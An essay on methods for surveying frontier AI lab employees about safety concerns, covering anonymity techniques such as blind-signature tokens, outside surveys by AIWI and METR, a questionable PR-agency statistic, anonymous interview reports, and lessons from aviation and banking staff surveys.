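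John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tried the method on a sensitive subject in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They surveyed more than 2,000 academic psychologists and told some of them that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the others. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, though with numbers that small the difference could be due to chance. Donations are useful in a lab survey because the organiser can add up the scores and pay a charity without learning who any respondent is.

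Prelec's proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that there are many respondents, that they share similar starting assumptions, and that everyone else is honest. If staff expect frightened colleagues to answer no, "yes" will be rarer than it should be and will score badly, so the method could reward silence. A lab could afford a reward large enough to offset the $100 that a critical answer might cost an employee through the share price, but not the $20,000 expected loss from a 1% risk of dismissal. The method would have to supplement anonymity rather than replace it.

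It also rewards people for saying what they believe, whether or not they are right. For capability questions, an organiser can do better by asking for predictions that can later be checked, such as the chance that a model will complete a certain week-long project without help by March. She can then score each prediction against what happened, much as Google's markets did. Over several rounds, staff who let their hopes for the company influence their forecasts would score worse than those who didn't, and the organiser could give their forecasts less weight. This requires linking each person's forecasts over time, so respondents would need lasting pseudonyms, and each new forecast would add to the evidence about who they were.

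## Surveys run by outside parties

Employees may be more candid if their employer never handles their responses, and an outside organiser can publish results that a lab would rather keep private. But the organiser has to reach the staff and confirm that they work where they claim to, and the lab controls the easiest ways of doing both.

### Who holds the list, the answers and the right to publish

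A lab can pay a contractor to run its survey. The lab provides a staff list, so the contractor can invite everyone, send reminders and calculate a response rate. The contractor collects the raw answers, but the contract determines whether managers may ask for them, and the lab normally decides which results to publish. A contractor that wants to be rehired also has a reason to avoid displeasing the lab.

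An independent organiser working without the lab's help doesn't have the lab as a client, so it keeps the answers and can publish what it likes, unless the lab takes it to court. However, without a staff list it can't tell how many people saw the invitation or whether the people who answered work at the lab.

A regulator could also appoint a body to run the survey. With the right legal powers, that body could demand the staff list, keep the answers away from the lab and publish on its own schedule. Legislators would have to grant those powers first, and employees would have to trust a government body with their answers.

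| Organiser | Who holds the staff list? | Who holds the raw answers? | Who decides what to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor paid by the lab | The lab and the contractor | The contractor, and the lab if the contract allows it | Usually the lab |
| Independent organiser without the lab's help | Only the lab | The organiser | The organiser |
| Body appointed by a regulator | The lab, and the body if it can demand a copy | The body | The body or the regulator |

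A lab could improve on the arrangement in the first row by giving up its right, in the contract, to read the forms or block the results. Readers of a contractor's survey should therefore check the terms of the contract before interpreting the percentages.

### AIWI's survey of six labs

AIWI's independent 2026 survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. The core part takes about five minutes and the extended part another ten. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

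AIWI promises not to compare or rank the companies, and tells respondents that making their employer look better or worse won't help or hurt it. This is a sensible way to address bias from equity, since a result that nobody can attribute to Anthropic is unlikely to move Anthropic's share price. The drawback, as with pooling safety teams across labs, is that readers can't tell which company has a problem.

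AIWI plans to publish a report, but its survey website does not yet give any results. Any analysis of them will need to account for self-selection. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so employees who distrust their company's reporting channels are probably more likely to hear of the survey and to answer it.

The website's privacy promises include "No IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection". Further down, AIWI says it will "monitor metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns" to help check that respondents are real lab employees. The two statements can't both be literally true. AIWI may mean that it records how people move through the form but nothing about their device or location, which would be unlikely to identify anyone. But it wants to reach security engineers, among others, and any who notice the contradiction may wonder whether its other promises are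 also loosely worded.

The other checks can also give away information:

- **Entry points.** AIWI uses its recruitment methods to get a first indication of where respondents work. If it gave each lab its own link, the link would reveal the employer of someone who had skipped that question.
- **Trivia questions.** A correct answer to a question that only Anthropic staff could answer identifies the respondent as Anthropic staff.
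- **Removing anomalies.** AIWI deletes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith. An employee who deliberately blurs her role or tenure to protect herself may produce exactly that sort of conflict.

AIWI suggests that Google users who want to book an interview under an email alias add "+survey" to their username, but the resulting address still shows the original username before the plus sign. Apple's alias service, which AIWI also recommends, is much safer because it generates a random address.

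AIWI can't simply drop its checks, because a few impostors can badly distort a small survey. Suppose 100 real employees answer and 20 of them say they are afraid to raise concerns. If 20 outsiders with a grudge against AI companies also take the survey and all give that answer, the result rises from 20% to 33%. Someone acting for a lab could lower the result just as easily.

### Proving employment without giving a name

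Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique, can resolve this conflict. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed them in the early 1980s, originally for digital cash. Making one is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, where the signature transfers to the paper inside but the signer never sees what is on it.

In a staff survey, the paper would be a token, a long random number that lets its holder answer once. An issuer, such as a university, checks that a person works at the lab and signs her token without seeing it. The issuer has a public number e, which anyone can use to check a signature, and a secret number d, which only it can use to make one. Everyone works with remainders after division by a public number n, and the issuer chooses e and d so that raising a number to one power undoes raising it to the other. The process then has four steps:

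1. The employee's device picks a random token t and a second random number r, and sends the issuer t × r^e.
2. The issuer checks that she is an employee who hasn't yet had a token, and raises what she sent to the power d. This gives t^d × r.
3. Her device divides by r, which leaves t^d, a valid signature on t.
4. Later, she submits t and t^d with her answers. The organiser raises t^d to the power e, confirms that the result is t, and rejects the form if somebody has already used that token.

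A small example shows that this works. Let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose her token is 5 and her r is 2. She sends the remainder when 5 × 2³ = 40 is divided by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and she divides by 2 to get 14. The organiser checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which is her token. The issuer saw only the 7, which a different token and r could also have produced.

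Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also sign a scrambled version of the token, because otherwise anyone could invent a signature and work backwards to a token that matched it.

AIWI currently has to collect participants' identities and their answers in the same place. The token separates them, so the issuer knows only who took part, and the organiser sees the answers without knowing who gave them. If a court ordered the issuer to hand over its records, they would list the people who had asked for tokens but contain no answers.

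Respondents could still be identified in several ways. If only three people at a lab request a token, a manager who learns their names knows that every form from that lab came from one of them. It would be better to issue a token to everyone, including people who don't intend to answer. The timing may also identify an employee who collects a token at 10:02 and uses it at 10:03, so her device should wait before using it. A dishonest issuer could sign each person's token with a different secret key, then identify her by the key that matches her signature. Her device can prevent this by accepting only signatures that match a single published key.

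A lab could easily issue the tokens because it has a complete staff list, but it could also make extra ones and submit favorable answers itself. A university couldn't get the staff list without the lab's help, so it would have to check payslips or send a code to each person's work email, which the lab can monitor. Staff might reasonably hesitate to show a stranger their payslip for a ten-minute survey.

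Tokens don't protect an employee who describes a recognisable incident in a comment, and they don't help an organiser whose invitation most people ignore.

### METR's 349 technical workers

METR's survey from February to April 2026 shows how hard it is for an outside party to reach people. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. The rate was far higher among METR's staff and their contacts, and METR says its results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias.

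At a 2% response rate, a survey of a lab the size of Anthropic (5,300 employees) would get about 106 answers. The chance of getting at least one answer from a 12-person safety team would be about 22% (1 − 0.98^12). If 20% of respondents said they were worried, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 0.4% to 98.4%.

Paying respondents makes anonymity harder because the organiser needs somewhere to send the money. In its survey about AI tools, METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200, or roughly $49,000 altogether. It knew enough about participants' employers and locations to have Claude Opus 4.6 estimate their salaries. Holding such information is reasonable in a survey about AI tools, but in a survey about retaliation, an employer that obtained the payment records could use them to work out who might have responded. An organiser could instead end the form with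 a second blindly signed token that respondents could exchange for a gift card.

METR checked whether the answers made sense more carefully than most survey organisers do. It dropped ten of the 359 respondents because their answers contained too many anomalies, such as working time that added up to far more than 100%. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed on at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought that AI agents were probably doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity.

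An outsider could rarely run that last check on lab staff, because most of their work is secret. This is one advantage of a survey inside a company, and METR would like major AI companies to repeat its survey with consistent questions.

Other outside surveys reach more people but take a long time to publish. AI Impacts, a research group, collected answers from 1,489 people in December 2024, about a tenth of those it had approached. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the results came out in September 2026. The mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 18%, and the median was 10%. By the time of publication, the answers were 21 months old and predated most of the models that lab staff now argue about.

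### The 82% headline

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a study in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. If those percentages refer to the people who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents had done so at least partly because of equity. If sound, these data would be some of the most direct evidence available on how money silences staff.

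The headline, "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety", overstates the result, because the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. Someone who once let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy would count, even if she had never had a safety concern. The 82% also includes people who had kept quiet only once; 54% said they had done so more than once.

Mousicos describes the respondents as "AI workers", a label that covers both a researcher at OpenAI and a programmer at a start-up that builds an app on OpenAI's models. The headline figures don't show whether any respondent worked at a frontier lab, so they can't serve as an estimate for frontier lab staff.

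The study came from Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. Three months earlier, Harrison Dupré's *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (2026) had revealed that the agency was pitching stories to journalists through invented employees. PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) reports that the founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 names were fabricated. One headshot still had a watermark from a website that generates faces.

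Movchan, quoted in Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026), said that the agency's emails had started having delivery problems a few months earlier, and that as a temporary measure it had bought ready-made email accounts, which came with names and pictures. But a freelance journalist then found dozens of the pitches in her inbox, including one from the previous October.

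This doesn't prove that the agency invented any survey respondents. Tech.eu's reporter had also received many legitimate pitches from Movchan that led to interviews with real founders. But readers of a survey trust that its respondents exist, and this agency had recently made people up. The agency also sells publicity, so a startling result was good for its business, accurate or not. Before relying on the 82%, a reader should want to see the full questionnaire, the number of respondents, their types of employer and how the agency recruited them.

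### Interviews with people whom readers can't identify

Interviews avoid some of these problems, because an interviewer can check a person's job and ask follow-up questions. In 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to TIME. It passed on some of the employees' private concerns without naming the people or the labs.

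One person said a lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared that a lab couldn't contain a highly capable system, though the lab thought it might build one soon. The report also claimed that many technical staff privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing the labs' models.

Readers couldn't check the complaints, or tell whether they concerned one lab or four, or whether "many" meant five people or fifty. Every lab could assume that the report was describing a competitor, and a lab that had been unfairly accused couldn't defend itself. The 200 experts were also not a sample of lab staff. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told TIME that the project had become a clearing house for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe, which suggests that worried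 people were especially likely to take part.

Harris also gave a reason for the secrecy besides fear of being fired. Many of the people he spoke to expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Such an employee might gladly answer an anonymous survey, since it would let her raise concerns without losing that influence.

Journalists still rely on similar interviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two labs. Some employees reportedly worried that unreleased systems were becoming too powerful to ever release safely, and suspected that their leaders cared more about winning the race.

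Axios improved on Gladstone by naming the companies and reporting disagreement among staff. Some researchers thought that people would always be able to control the models, while others wanted to halt all training of new ones. Two dozen interviews can show that both camps exist, but not how large they are. The sources were confidential rather than strictly anonymous, because reporters normally know whom they are quoting.

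Palisade Research, a nonprofit, put named people on camera. It has released 12 of 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SMARTmania. Palisade acknowledges that the participants aren't representative, because it found them through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most willing to take part, and safety teams are over-represented. The only participant from Anthropic has left the company.

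Viewers of a filmed interview can judge each speaker's knowledge and interests. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages them to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. But filming excludes anyone who would speak only anonymously, and those are the people staff surveys most need to include.

### Access on the lab's terms

A lab may be hostile to an organiser that surveys its staff without its consent. Transformer reports that AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter after contacting a company and asking its employees whether they supported internal channels for whistleblowers. AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, was comfortable with the organisation's legal position but regretted the time and energy the dispute took.

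The letter was about that campaign, not the 2026 survey. It may still affect the survey, because employees who hear that an AI company threatened the organiser could reasonably wonder how the company would treat them.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the company's 16-person staff survey. METR got much better access for this review but accepted restrictions in return. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished document about the evidence behind the report, and the team could discuss it with Anthropic staff on Slack. The two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, though METR could tell readers about any redactions. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication.

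Anthropic made no redactions and let METR publish the conclusion that its evidence was inadequate. This is a point in Anthropic's favour, though outsiders can't know whether METR would have written anything differently if Anthropic had not had a veto. The agreement limited the damage a veto could do by allowing METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have noticed and asked why. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

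A veto over publication would be worse for a staff survey than for a document review, because employees who know that the company can block the results have less reason to answer. Critics are probably the most likely to expect it to do so. Even a right to redact, which Anthropic used extensively on METR's later report, could let a lab remove the most important figure. A survey contract could limit redactions to a short list, such as trade secrets and security details, and require the organiser to publish the number of passages removed.

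Lab staff may soon have regular contact with outsiders. SMARTmania reports that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Anthropic also promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Public accounts of these promises don't make clear whether the evaluators may question staff in confidence. Anthropic has already let METR interview staff, but interviews conducted by outsiders aren't necessarily confidential. The lab might choose the interviewees, have a lawyer sit in, or read the quotations before publication. Meetings arranged through a company calendar also leave a record of who spoke to the evaluator and when.

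Embedded evaluators could avoid the last problem by interviewing a random sample of staff, including many who have nothing to report. A manager who saw an engineer's name in the calendar would then learn only that she had been picked. The evaluators would also need to keep their notes on their own systems, and the lab would have to promise not to ask for them.

### Lessons from aviation and banking

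Other industries have tried outside surveys of staff on a larger scale, with mixed results.

| Survey | Size | Protection for staff | What the public got | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's survey of pilots, 2001–2004 | Nearly 30,000 interviews | A promise of confidentiality | Edited data, three years after interviewing ended | NASA at first refused to release the data |
| US expert panel on Boeing, 2023–2024 | Over 250 interviews, plus seven surveys | The panel named no interviewees | A full report with 53 recommendations | The work started two years after Congress ordered it |
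| UK Financial Services Culture Board, from 2016 | About 80,000 bank staff in 2019 | Only combined results were public | Results for the sector, without naming firms | The public couldn't tell which banks did badly |

For its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), NASA hired a contractor to telephone pilots and ask how often they had recently experienced events such as near misses. NASA didn't need the airlines' cooperation, because it could sample pilots from the government's register of licensed pilots. AI researchers don't need a licence, so nobody has an equivalent list of frontier lab staff.

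NASA's independence from the airlines didn't guarantee publication. When the Associated Press requested the data in 2007, NASA refused, partly on the grounds that releasing it could damage public confidence in the airlines. Congress objected, and NASA published an edited version on the last day of that year, saying the edits protected the pilots' confidentiality. That was a legitimate aim, but an organiser that decides what to remove only after seeing the answers can easily remove too much. Organisers should settle the format and publication date before the survey begins.

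The data were also hard to interpret because two pilots on the same flight could both report the same near miss, so the number of reports didn't equal the number of incidents. Reports of skipped safety tests have the same problem because dozens of people at a lab might know about one skipped test.

The Boeing panel is the closest model for a body appointed by an AI regulator. Congress ordered the review in December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the Federal Aviation Administration named the experts in January 2023. They visited six Boeing sites and read more than 4,000 pages of company documents. Their report, published in February 2024, described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

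The panel also explained part of what employees were afraid of. Boeing had reorganised the unit that certifies its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, which made retaliation against the unit's members harder. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking used to decide whom to furlough. A questionnaire alone would probably have shown that employees were afraid, but not how managers could retaliate. A similar panel at an AI lab could look at who decides on bonuses and new equity grants.

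Because of the two-year delay, the report appeared seven weeks after a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The experts had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, and earlier recommendations might not have prevented this one, but Boeing would have had longer to act on them.

In British banking, the Financial Services Culture Board, originally the Banking Standards Board, surveyed staff at firms that had joined voluntarily. It gave each firm its own results and a comparison with the others, but published only the overall results. Banks therefore had little reason to fear taking part, and the survey covered nearly 30 firms in 2019.

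The member firms also paid for the board through subscriptions, and it closed in 2023. A similar body for frontier labs would have far fewer members. If its members were the six companies in AIWI's survey, and two of them disliked their results and stopped paying, it would lose a third of its members, quite possibly the ones the public most needed to know about.
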